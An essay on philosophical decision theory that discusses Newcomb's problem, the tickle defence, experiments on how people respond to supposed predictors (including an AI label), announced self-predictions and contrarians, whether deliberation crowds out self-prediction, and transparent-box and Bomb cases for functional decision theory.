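David Lewis accepted that this works for a fully rational person who knows her own mind. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, whose choices may depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, or who can't quite tell how strong these are before they act. Huttegger (2023) replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that we should compare the best version of each theory, regardless of whether ordinary people can carry them out.

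A more damaging reply is that the common cause might affect how you decide as well as what you want. Eells ruled this out for rational people because, he argued, they would all use the correct decision rule. Neal objects that people have argued about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many careful thinkers must be using the wrong rule, whichever rule is right. This seems correct, and it matters more for Newcomb's problem than for smoking. Everyone in front of the boxes wants money and knows the rules. If one-boxers and two-boxers have nearly the same beliefs and desires, the predictor must be detecting something else, most likely how they reason.

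You might also notice how you reason and try to use that as your tickle. Brian Skyrms modelled a follower of EDT who learns about herself this way while she deliberates. At first she leans towards one box, because her act is still good evidence about the forecast. As she grows surer of what she will do, her act becomes weaker evidence, and taking both boxes begins to look better. She can get stuck at a point where the two options are equally good. There she is nearly certain that she will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

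Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop thinking there. If she keeps examining her attitudes while the options are tied, the remaining correlation shrinks and she ends up taking both boxes. He accepts that this fails if she believes the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can learn by reflection. Khan finds another limit in a problem where Death has predicted which of two cities a woman will be in tomorrow, and she survives only if she is in the other. Huttegger's kind of deliberation always leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here the result depends on exactly how the woman learns about her attitudes.

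In an example from Viger and colleagues, a woman convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the predictor, Cassandra, must have been convinced too, and at the last moment takes both. They argue that this change of heart will also have left signs beforehand, so Cassandra could foresee it even if the woman could not, and that Cassandra would remain 99% accurate even if every contestant tried it.

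So the tickle defence works against a predictor that detects only your inclination, but not against one that also foresees what you will do about that inclination, as a predictor that simulated you might. A chooser who feels drawn to taking just one box therefore needs to know how the predictor makes its forecasts before she can treat that feeling as proof that the million is there.

### How people respond to a predictor in experiments

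Experimenters have put people in front of supposed predictors, but mostly haven't asked them whether they thought the record applied to them. In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), 40 participants chose between a box that might hold 250 points and that box plus another 20 points. They were told that a program, which was actually fictitious, had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They were also told that 92% of people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. At those rates, taking one box is worth an average of 230 points and taking both is worth 62.5, and 65% of the participants took one box.

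Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, although they don't believe they can. Ahmed suggested that the participants thought the program had picked up their initial inclinations. If so, they already knew those inclinations, and even according to EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little reason to suppose they thought this. He finds too little information to tell whether they were rationally convinced that the figures applied to them, and with only about a dollar at stake, they may not have given it much thought.

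People can respond very differently to the same record. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online surveys in which people imagined a game show host offering them $1,000. A machine had already put $1 million in their bank account if it had predicted they would refuse. In both surveys, the machine had made 2 million predictions without an error. In the first survey, 84.8% of 99 people refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to taking one box. In the second, only 33.7% of 92 people refused.

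The second survey added a sentence saying that the machine worked from information collected beforehand, and its comprehension questions drew attention to what would happen if the machine were wrong. The researchers think the questions had the larger effect. The cause is hard to isolate because the surveys also used different recruitment platforms and each excluded about 70% of its participants, mostly for failing checks. But the machine's record was the same in both surveys, so it can't explain the difference.

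The largest recent experiments gave people no track record for the predictor. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, run between February 2025 and March 2026. In the main task, one box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly, although no prediction had been made. Others read that a random device had filled it.

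| Study | Participants | Share taking one box (or the equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI 41%, random wheel 26% |
| 2 | 601 | AI 45%, AI after a chat 42%, random device 15.3% |
| 3, three imagined everyday choices | 303 | AI 26.7%, human expert 36.6%, no predictor 10.6% |

Naito and Shirado also asked participants in the second study, after they had chosen, to estimate how often in 100 new plays the system would predict the choice they had just made. The average answer was about 62% for the AI and 50% for the random device. Some participants had first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, but this had almost no effect on their estimates or choices. The label "AI" was apparently enough to make people expect some accuracy.

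Even under EDT, an accuracy of 62% doesn't justify one-boxing when the prize is only three times the sure amount, because the threshold is then two-thirds. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. People who took one box also gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy to people who took both, so their choices didn't depend simply on those estimates.

Naito and Shirado infer that one-boxers were more inclined to treat their own act as evidence of the prediction. Only some of the written explanations fit this. One participant expected the AI to see a cautious person who would take both boxes, so they did the opposite and took one box, which was empty if they were right about the AI.

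In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. In the two-box group, the $3 box was empty every time, yet 30.6% took only that box in the final round. That share had fallen since the first round, so the prediction came true more often. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although it never changed a forecast. Anyone who saw only those totals would have thought the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

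## Judging whether to believe an announced prediction of your own choice

Almost everyone in the records so far chose without knowing the prediction. Someone who hears the prediction before choosing can react to it. This raises the questions of whether an announced prediction can stay accurate and whether she can reasonably believe it while she is still deciding.

### Four ways to respond to an announcement

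Suppose a predictor in a café tells each customer, before she orders, whether she will have tea or coffee. Everyone then orders one or the other. With two possible announcements and two possible replies to each, a customer can respond in only four ways. The table gives made-up numbers for 1,000 customers.

| Way of responding | Customers | Order on hearing "tea" | Order on hearing "coffee" | Announcement that would come true |
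|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always has tea | 400 | Tea | Tea | "Tea" |
| Never has tea | 300 | Coffee | Coffee | "Coffee" |
| Follows the announcement | 200 | Tea | Coffee | Either |
| Contrarian | 100 | Coffee | Tea | Neither |

A predictor that knew how every customer would respond would announce "tea" to the 400 who always have it and "coffee" to the 300 who never do. It would be right whichever drink it announced to the 200 who follow the announcement. But a contrarian will order whichever drink it doesn't announce, so it can be right about 900 customers at most.

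In general, if d is the share of contrarians, a predictor that has to announce a forecast to everyone can be right about at most 1 − d of people, however skilled it is. If c is the share who follow the announcement, even the worst predictor has an accuracy of at least c, because it is right about all of those followers. In the café the range runs from 20% to 90%, and skill matters only for the 700 customers who order the same thing whatever they hear. A predictor with no skill that says "tea" to everybody will be right 60% of the time.

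Real people are less consistent than this, and an agreeable customer may become contrarian when she is tired. The limit still holds if d is the share of occasions on which people are contrarian.

Announcing a probability doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a rebel called Bob. If someone puts the probability that he will do something at 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if someone puts it below 50%, he does. Every announced probability is therefore wrong. If the predictor announces 70%, for example, Bob certainly won't do it. The predictor could be right about a milder contrarian. If her chance of having tea were always 100% minus the announced figure, an announcement of 50% would be correct.

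### Concealed and announced records

The machine in Askell's example is right about Bob 99% of the time when he hasn't seen its prediction. If the researchers show him each prediction first and he rebels successfully every time, all of those predictions will be wrong.

Something similar would happen in the café, on a smaller scale. Suppose the predictor has been sealing its forecasts in envelopes and has been right about all 1,000 customers. If it starts reading its forecasts aloud, it will be wrong about the 100 contrarians, or about 600 if there were that many. You can't tell from the sealed record how many errors to expect, because contrarians defy a forecast only when they hear it.

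The predictor could even fall short of the 1 − d limit. A customer might order coffee if nobody spoke to her, but tea after either announcement, because the conversation reminds her that she has been drinking too much coffee. She isn't a contrarian, but the sealed forecast for her, "coffee", becomes wrong when the predictor reads it out. To do as well as it can, a predictor that begins announcing has to learn how people react to announcements, which its old record doesn't cover.

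An announced record can also overstate the predictor's skill. If every customer followed the announcement, the predictor would have a perfect score without knowing anything about anyone. Ismael (2019) gives a pure example in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. If an oracle is asked what answer is about to appear in its output channel, whatever it displays will be true. If it is asked whether the answer about to appear is "no", it can't answer correctly. From an announced record of 95%, you can infer that at most 5% of the people in it behaved as contrarians, but not that the predictor is good at telling people apart.

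As with the groups in the last section, how much a listener should believe an announced prediction depends on what she knows about herself. Suppose the skilled announcer in the café says "tea" to the 400 customers who always have it, to all 200 who follow the announcement and to half the contrarians. Of the 650 who hear "tea", 600 order it, or 92%. A customer who hears "tea" and knows nothing relevant about herself should therefore be 92% confident that she will order it. But one who knows that she has tea every day can be certain, and one who knows that she is a contrarian should expect to have coffee.

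### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers have mostly discussed contrarians in connection with determinism. A universe is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix its state at every later time. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if this intelligence met a small box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

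A box that does the opposite of whatever prediction it is given would be easy to build from ordinary parts, with nothing random in it. Even an intelligence that knows exactly how the box is wired will predict wrongly if it has to feed its prediction into the box. This is the paradox of predictability. Michael Scriven published the best-known version in 1965, in a paper that treated contrary behaviour as a limit on predicting people. Karl Popper had already made a similar point about classical physics.

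In Scriven's version, the predictor doesn't announce its prediction, but the chooser has the same information, so she can work out what it will predict and do the opposite. Much of the later discussion was about whether the predictor could win by calculating faster. Ismael avoids that question by making the predictor reveal its forecast to the box, which can then do the opposite however fast the predictor calculates.

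The setup seems less paradoxical once you work through an example. A prediction fed into the box is right only if the light flashes the predicted colour, but the box is wired to flash the other colour, so any prediction fed in will be wrong. Suppose the predictor is going to feed in "green". The light will then flash red, and anyone who knows what the predictor is about to do, including the predictor itself, can foresee this. The predictor could write "red" in a private notebook and be right, but if it fed "red" into the box instead, the light would flash green.

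Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, made the same observation about a machine that reads predictions from punched cards. Nobody would credit the machine with free will, so the ability to frustrate predictions can hardly be evidence that people have it. To predict what someone will decide, you need only keep your prediction from her. Oldenquist suggests making it from a dungeon or a distant planet, in case you are tempted to tell her.

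The box is itself deterministic, so it doesn't show that determinism is false. Ismael thinks the mistake is to infer from determinism that there could be a perfect predictor inside the universe, and gives two reasons. First, the laws fix the future only given the complete state of the universe, and a predictor inside it could collect facts forever without being sure it had them all. Relativity makes this worse, because light from a distant event may reach the box just before it flashes without having reached the predictor in time. Second, the prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts, so a predictor that reveals its forecast has to allow for the effect of revealing it, and no forecast revealed to a contrarian can come true.

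Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that limits on a predictor's knowledge have nothing to do with the paradox. Syrakos thinks the paradox shows only that you can't predict something while acting to prove yourself wrong. Syrakos is right about the box, where the intelligence fails even with complete information. But Ismael also makes the point about interference, and the argument about information answers the separate question of whether determinism guarantees that anything in the world could know its whole future.

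Askell treats the puzzle as a choice between three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Some process always does the opposite of any prediction about it that it receives.
- The predictions of the one actually get through to the other.

People usually give up one of the first two. In computer science they drop universal prediction and conclude that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. In stories about time travel they drop the successful rebel and say that you can't go back and kill your grandfather before he has children. You could also suppose that the machine breaks down whenever someone tries to show Bob its prediction, but there is no independent reason to expect that. In Bob's case, universal prediction is the easiest to give up, and the loss is small. As Askell says, it may not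 be surprising that a prediction often fails when it affects the thing it is about.

### A predictor that can stay silent

The 1 − d limit applies to a predictor that must announce a prediction to everyone. If the café's predictor is allowed to withhold predictions, it can achieve a perfect record by announcing them only to the 900 customers who aren't contrarians.

A puzzle from an online forum turns on this freedom. Omega, the alien predictor from earlier, is now never wrong and never lies. It appears in front of you and says it has predicted that you will give it $5. What do you do? The person who posed the puzzle thought the answer was obvious: you will hand over $5, because otherwise Omega would have been wrong. Many readers were uneasy about this, since they could easily imagine refusing. (One proposed to attack Omega with a sock containing 500 pennies, which is at least the right amount.)

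Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that your reaction to a prediction helps determine which prediction you hear. If he walked up to people, told them that he was truthful and good at predicting, and said they would give him $5, they would give him nothing. He knows this, so he wouldn't say it. A truthful and accurate predictor says "you will give me $5" only to people who will pay after hearing it, perhaps because they are generous or because Omega is also offering them $10 in return.

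This removes the apparent conflict between Omega's accuracy and your freedom to refuse. If you are someone who would refuse, the scene in the puzzle doesn't happen to you. If a stranger says the words and you find that you are keeping your money, you have learned that the stranger isn't Omega. (The case is harder when the prediction has also fixed what you stand to gain, which is the subject of the next section.)

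A perfect record of announcements is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. Suppose the café's predictor can't tell tea drinkers from coffee drinkers but is very good at spotting the 200 people who follow announcements. If it speaks only to them, it will never be wrong. It can also decide what they drink. Ismael makes this point about the oracle, which can choose its answer freely when any answer would make itself true.

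If a predictor avoids speaking to contrarians, the fact that it spoke to you is evidence that you aren't one, which counts in favour of its forecast. You would still want to know how many people it turned away, as you would with any selective predictor.

### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

An announced prediction can stay accurate if the person it concerns isn't a contrarian. Whether she can believe it while she is still deciding is a separate question.

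Maria has until Friday to accept or decline a job in another city. On Monday her oldest friend tells her that she will accept. The friend has announced nine predictions about Maria's big decisions before, and all nine were correct. We assume the friend didn't avoid predicting the difficult ones. These predictions were announced and were about Maria herself, so the record has neither of the faults in the café example. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the tenth prediction is right at 10/11, or about 91%. Can Maria reasonably be 91% confident on Tuesday that she will accept, even though she hasn't made up her mind?

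In the 1960s several philosophers thought it impossible to know what you will decide before you decide it. On Oldenquist's account, Stuart Hampshire, Carl Ginet and David Pears argued that someone who knows what she will try to do has nothing left to decide, because she has either decided already or thinks the matter isn't up to her. Richard Taylor similarly claimed that you can't deliberate about whether to do something if you already know whether you will. These arguments don't rule out Maria's 91%, which is well short of knowledge. Oldenquist also notes that even a decision doesn't give you knowledge of what you will do, since you may falter, change your mind or die tomorrow.

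Oldenquist's article also contains an argument about causes. If Maria tries to predict her decision from everything that might influence it, she must include the influence of her own prediction, then the influence of her conclusion about that, and so on without end. This is an obstacle to a complete causal prediction, but Maria doesn't need one. She is relying on her friend's record, which already reflects any influence that hearing a prediction has on her, because her friend announced the nine earlier predictions too.

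Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended a more radical view, that you shouldn't assign any probability to what you will do while you are deliberating. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that every option must remain a serious possibility for you, meaning that nothing you fully believe rules it out. Under the strong thesis, you shouldn't have any credence about whether you will choose a particular option. Maria could be sure that she will either accept or decline, but she couldn't assign a probability of 91%, 50% or any other figure to accepting.

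The main arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. Philosophers often measure a credence by the odds at which someone is willing to bet. If you would pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, your credence in rain is 70%. Spohn noticed that this doesn't work for your own acts. Suppose someone offers Maria two tickets that pay only if she accepts a job. One costs $95 and pays $100, and the other costs $10 and pays $15. By the usual measure, the first is worth buying only if her credence that she will accept is above 95%, and the second only if it is above 67%. But Maria can make $5 on either ticket by taking the job, so whether she buys one depends on whether she wants the job plus $5, regardless of the odds.

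Levi's own argument starts from the same observation. Suppose Maria prefers to accept, even slightly. She should then be willing to pay any price up to $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if she accepts, because she can accept and collect. Her betting rate for accepting is therefore 1. If that rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will accept, and declining is no longer a serious possibility. That leaves her only one option, so she can't use a theory of rational choice to compare options. Levi concludes that she should have no such credence.

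Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, criticises these arguments. One objection, which Levi quotes, is that Maria could be willing to buy the ticket and take the job together without being willing to buy the ticket considered by itself, because she might doubt that she will take the job. Levi replies that if Maria is really choosing, buying the ticket and taking the job is one of her options, and she should fully believe that she will carry out whichever option she chooses. If she really doubts that, he thinks, she is no longer deliberating about the job.

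In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the link between credences and bets altogether, because a bet can change the thing you are betting on. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if a million dollars depended on it, he would expect to be awake at five in the morning. A bet on your own choice also changes how likely you are to make it, so the odds you would accept don't measure how likely you thought the choice was before the bet.

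He also denies that a rational person must be certain of choosing the best option. She may doubt her own rationality. Even if she doesn't, she may need time to find out which option is best, and until then she can be unsure which one she will take. This fits Maria well, since she has four more days of thinking to do because she doesn't yet know what she prefers.

Hájek's examples show how strange the ban on credences would be in practice. On Sunday, before she began to deliberate, Maria could have had a credence that she would accept the offer. It would have to disappear when she started deliberating and return when she finished. She would also lose credences about other subjects. If she is sure that her flat will be empty next month if and only if she takes the job, she can't have a credence about the flat either. And she ought normally to adopt an expert's probability, but under the strong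 thesis she couldn't adopt one for her own choice, even from her friend, who is about as close to an expert on Maria as anyone could be.

These objections seem decisive against the claim that Maria can't reasonably be 91% confident. Levi grants that she could have this credence without contradicting herself, but calls it "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Spohn likewise argued that probabilities for acts play no role in decision making. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova states the thesis as a claim about the use of evidence: when you are deciding what to do, it isn't rational to take into account evidence about what you are likely to do.

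That claim is more plausible, because "I will probably accept, so I should accept" is a terrible argument. James Joyce, whom Askell quotes, thinks such reasoning is always fallacious, although he allows people to have credences about their own choices. But the claim is still too strong, because Maria can use her 91% credence to decide other things, such as whether to spend Wednesday evening looking at flats in the new city. Sometimes the credence is also relevant to the choice itself. Suppose Death waits in the city he predicted you would visit. If you follow CDT, you value going to one city by how likely Death is to be in the other. Gallow (2022) shows in *Decision and foreknowledge* that if Death's forecasts are perfect, this probability equals your credence that you will go to the other city.

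Askell gives a more ordinary exception. Bob enjoys doing the opposite of what people expect, so their expecting him to do something gives him a reason not to do it. If Maria would enjoy surprising her friend, Monday's prediction gives her a small reason to decline. Askell also considers a version in which Bob defies his own predictions. He does something if and only if his credence that he will do it is below 50%, so no credence he could settle on would be accurate. Deliberation does rule out accurate prediction in this case, but only because Bob deliberates in such a peculiar way.

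### Trusting the prediction while still having to decide

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that Maria could believe her friend without having in effect already decided, because predicting and deciding answer different questions. Suppose you expect to lose a tennis match because your opponent is better, while another player decides to lose hers on purpose. You both foresee a defeat, but you reached that belief from evidence about whether you will lose, whereas she reached it from reasons for losing. Evidence about whether you will do something, however strong, doesn't answer the question of whether to do it.

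To show how far apart the questions are, Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime by controlling your thoughts, and you believe them. To walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, for some reason such as being tired of waiting. Your confidence that the scientists will succeed doesn't produce that decision, so they have to bring it about.

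In another of Hieronymi's examples, a friend confidently predicts that you will adopt a child. You trust her and admit, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is complicated, and you don't yet see the reasons the way she expects you to. As you come to see them that way over the following weeks, you don't have to set aside your belief in her prediction. You will probably trust it more, because she turns out to know you well.

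Hieronymi distinguishes whether you are certain of something from whether it is up to you, so you can be certain of something that is still up to you. The table uses three of her examples, with Hájek's choice of wine in the last cell.

| | You are certain what will happen | You are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Your decisions can't affect it | You will die someday | You have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal |
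| It depends on your decision | You will adopt the child | You will have red or white wine tonight |

Fatalism makes sense in the top row, where you can only plan around the outcome, but not in the bottom row, even if you are certain, because the adoption will happen only if you decide on it.

You can be certain what you will choose before you have decided. If you predict your choice by going over the reasons for it, they may persuade you as you go, so you sometimes decide without noticing. That doesn't apply to the adoption or to Maria's job, where the confidence comes from someone else's word. On Tuesday Maria can expect to accept the job without yet being able to say why it is worth moving for. By Friday she will need a reason to move, and her friend's prediction doesn't give her one.

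Hieronymi's account is harder to accept when someone is completely certain of her choice than when she is only confident. If Maria were absolutely certain that she would accept, she could still look for the reasons that will persuade her, but it would be odd for her to seriously consider the case for declining. This is Levi's weak thesis, and it is somewhat plausible. But it doesn't rule out believing a prediction because of the predictor's track record, since even an unbroken record like Omega's doesn't justify absolute certainty.

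### A prediction that you will choose badly

So far Maria's friend has predicted something she may well think sensible, but predictions can also be unwelcome. Gallow imagines that you can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. The oracle perceives the future much as other people perceive the present, and is generally right. What should you do?

Gallow recommends taking the $100. It was the better choice before the oracle spoke, and she has told you nothing that changes what you want or what either choice would get you. If you take the $1, she was right, and you may even have known in advance that you would take it, but the choice was still foolish. Your foreknowledge is no excuse, because you can know that something will happen without its being inevitable.

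Gallow compares this with lying in bed on the morning of an important meeting. You know you are going to sleep in, so you tell yourself that you will miss the meeting anyway and may as well stay in bed. The flaw is that you will miss the meeting only because you stay in bed. If you got up, you would make the meeting, so you wouldn't have known that you would miss it. Gallow concludes that deliberating well can destroy knowledge you would otherwise have had, and that you shouldn't take such knowledge for granted while you deliberate.

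Suppose that Maria's friend, with the same record, had told her on Monday that she would lose her nerve and decline. Maria should start with a credence of about 9% that she will accept. On Thursday, after three days of thought, she firmly intends to accept. Suppose that 95% of people who end up accepting such a job firmly intend to by the day before, and that 5% of people who end up declining have had the same intention and then lost their nerve. Her intention multiplies the odds that she will accept by 19, from 1 to 10 up to 19 to 10, so her credence should now be about 66%. She was right to believe her friend on Monday, and she is right to doubt her on Thursday. (If her friend had foreseen the intention as well, and predicted that she would form it and then give it up, it wouldn't be evidence against the prediction.)

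Some predictions reveal your choice less directly. In an example that Gallow takes from the philosopher Reuben Stern, you would enjoy smoking, but it causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells you that a future medical test will find that your lungs have blackened. Stern thinks you should smoke, since your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow supposes you are also very confident that only smoking could blacken them. He replies that you then know they will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever you do. If you smoke, smoking will blacken them. If you don't, you have good evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you misheard her.

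Gallow seems right about this version. Stern's advice is more tempting in another version, where a rare genetic condition might blacken your lungs whether or not you smoke. In that case, if you refrain, you should think you probably have the condition and that smoking would have done no further harm. So before you act on a prediction, you need to know whether it depends on the choice you are about to make.

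Sometimes it is reasonable to plan around an unwelcome prediction about yourself. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has just heard an embarrassing one from a friend. Pierre reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well tell it now and impress the popular crowd. This is plainly a betrayal, even if he is right about himself. But White thinks Pierre could be justified in telling the secret now to someone with whom it will do very little damage, if he expects to blurt it out later in company where it would do far more. In his view, you may use a prediction of your own bad behaviour to limit the harm, but not to gain benefits that you would have to give up if you behaved well. If Maria expects to lose her nerve by Friday and still thinks the job is right for her, she has a good reason to sign the contract on Tuesday.

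## Choosing once you know or have been told the prediction

Maria's potential gain from the job didn't depend on her friend's prediction. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has filled the boxes according to its prediction, so once you learn the prediction, you know how much each choice will pay.

### What the record is worth when you can see the money

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both boxes are transparent, and you can see the million. You will get $1,000,000 if you take only that box and $1,001,000 if you take both. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate these figures for a follower of CDT. A follower of EDT gets the same ones, because the visible contents screen off the predictor's record from her winnings, and R drops out of the calculation. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes, as they also do when the box is empty and the choice is between nothing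 and $1,000. The same reasoning applies to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 version and to the one Arntzenius discussed in 2008. It also applies to anyone who can deduce what is in a closed box, which is why Neal treats Cassandra's philosophy student as if her boxes were transparent.

If the predictor can't be wrong, taking both boxes in front of a visible million has probability zero, so EDT can't condition on that act to calculate its expected utility. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* avoids this by supposing that the predictor might be wrong next time.

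The record can still tell you about other things. Arbital describes a trick that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed. Suppose you have until evening to choose, and you resolve to take one box if the stock market rises today and both if it falls. If you find a full box in the morning, the predictor expects the market to rise. If rises and falls are equally common and the predictor is right about 90% of choices made in this way, the market will rise with probability 0.9, and you could make far more than $1,000 by betting on it. (A predictor that understood people but not markets would be right about only half of these choices, and the full box would tell you nothing.)

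Transparent boxes also make the record harder to check. The forecast is about what you would do if you saw the million, so if the predictor leaves the box empty, nobody finds out whether it was right. In Arbital's version, the success rate comes entirely from people who saw a full box, all of whom took only that box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, but the entry suggests they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

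A predictor can misjudge many people and still have a record that looks perfect. Suppose 70 people in 100 would take one box on seeing the million, and the predictor fills the box only for the ten who are easiest to predict. All ten take one box, so its record looks perfect, but it has misjudged the other 60, who never saw the million. Detecting these errors would require filling the box for some people at random, regardless of the prediction, and seeing what they did.

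### Comparing policies before you look

FDT's case for leaving the thousand behind rests on the policy you would choose before seeing anything. A policy is a rule for what to do in response to each thing you might see. Here you might see a full box or an empty one, and in either case you can take one box or both, so there are four policies. As before, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that you would take one box on seeing a full one. Suppose it is right 90% of the time about people who would do so, and 90% of the time about people who would not.

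| Policy | Chance of a full box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 90% | $900,100 |
| One box whatever you see | 90% | $900,000 |
| Both boxes whatever you see | 10% | $101,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 10% | $100,100 |

Someone with the first policy finds the million nine times in ten and collects $1,000 the other time, so she averages 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. Someone who always takes both finds the million only when the predictor errs, so she averages 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The first policy has the higher average whenever R is above about 0.50025.

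It also earns $100 more than one-boxing earns with an opaque box, because you can take the thousand when you see that the million isn't there. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also finds that FDT does better with transparent boxes than with opaque ones.

A follower of FDT applies this comparison even when she can see the million. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she recognises that she is running the procedure she runs when she sees a full box. The predictor's forecast depended on what that procedure would output, so she has it output "one box". They add that a good predictor can work out that followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, so those people will nearly always find the box empty.

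Comparing policies is not enough to get this result. If you compare the four policies after seeing the million, using your certainty that it is there, the best ones take both boxes. FDT's recommendation depends on using the probabilities you had before you looked. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls the idea "updatelessness" rather than policy selection.

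Parfit's Hitchhiker is the same problem without boxes. You are dying of thirst in a desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 when you get there. Once you are in the city, you know he predicted you would pay. Arriving corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the thousand behind. Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money, so the driver leaves them in the desert. It is easier to accept that you should pay the driver than that you should leave the thousand behind, but this may be partly due to gratitude, which the stated payoffs leave out.

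The ranking of policies depends on the rule for filling the box. Suppose the predictor instead puts in the million if it predicts that you would take only that box if you saw it *empty*. The best policy is then to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which averages $900,900. Followers of FDT and CDT would both take both boxes if they saw the million.

In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a demon fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, but Schwarz doesn't specify what the demon expects them to see. This leaves the value of one policy undetermined, that of taking one box if it is visibly full and both if it is empty. Either forecast about someone who follows this policy will come true, so she wins $1,000,000 if the demon predicts she will take one box and $1,000 if it predicts she will take both.

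A follower of CDT can accept every figure in the table. Before the predictor examines her, she should be willing to pay up to $799,100 to be bound to the first policy. But once the million is in front of her and nothing binds her, she takes both boxes. She disagrees with FDT about whether the value a policy had beforehand gives her a reason to follow it now.

### The Bomb case

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case in which following the better policy looks disastrous. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it, the bomb will go off and you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

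A long-dead predictor forecast your choice between Left and Right by running a simulation of you. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

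CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends Left. If your decision procedure outputs "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. He objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option with the best outcome when you are certain what each option will bring. He thinks FDT's recommendation is much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of EDT or CDT.

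The policy calculation depends on the error rate. Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $1 billion. A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb then has an expected cost of about a quadrillionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. But if the predictor were right only 99% of the time, the Left policy would have an expected cost of $10 million, and FDT would also recommend Right. At these values, FDT recommends Left only when the error rate is below one in ten million. The predictor's record makes no difference to a follower of CDT or EDT who can see the bomb.

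### What the predictor was predicting

Whether FDT recommends Left also depends on what the simulated chooser saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. One commenter on his post noted that she may have seen a bomb in Left or may have seen that Left was empty. The table shows what each policy leads to, except in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs.

| Policy | If the predictor forecast your choice on seeing a bomb | If she forecast your choice on seeing no bomb |
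|---|---|---|
| Left whatever you see | No bomb, pay nothing | No bomb, pay nothing |
| Left unless you see a bomb | Bomb, pay $100 | No bomb, pay nothing |
| Right whatever you see | Bomb, pay $100 | Bomb, pay $100 |

If she forecast what you would do on seeing no bomb, the best policy is the middle one, taking Left unless you see a bomb. It almost always costs nothing, and if she makes her rare mistake, you see the bomb and pay $100 instead of burning. FDT therefore recommends Right once you see the bomb, as do the other two theories. A commenter on a 2026 essay against FDT asked why FDT's followers wouldn't simply adopt this policy, and was right about this version. In the other version, the policy costs $100 nearly every time, and you can avoid paying only if you are someone who would take Left even after seeing a bomb there.

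The note raises the same issue, as Stuart Armstrong explains in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026). If the predictor writes the note before running the simulation, the note's wording can't depend on the result, so you can't learn from it whether there is a bomb. An informative note requires what Armstrong calls a counterfactual predictor, which forecasts what you would do in a situation that may never arise. For example, the predictor could work out how you would respond to a note saying there is a bomb, and leave that note and the bomb only if you would take Right.

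*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by rewriting the case as "Bomb*", in which there is no note and the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. (Taking the safe box no longer costs $100, but the box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up.) This version is the real test for FDT because the prediction is about exactly the choice you are now making.

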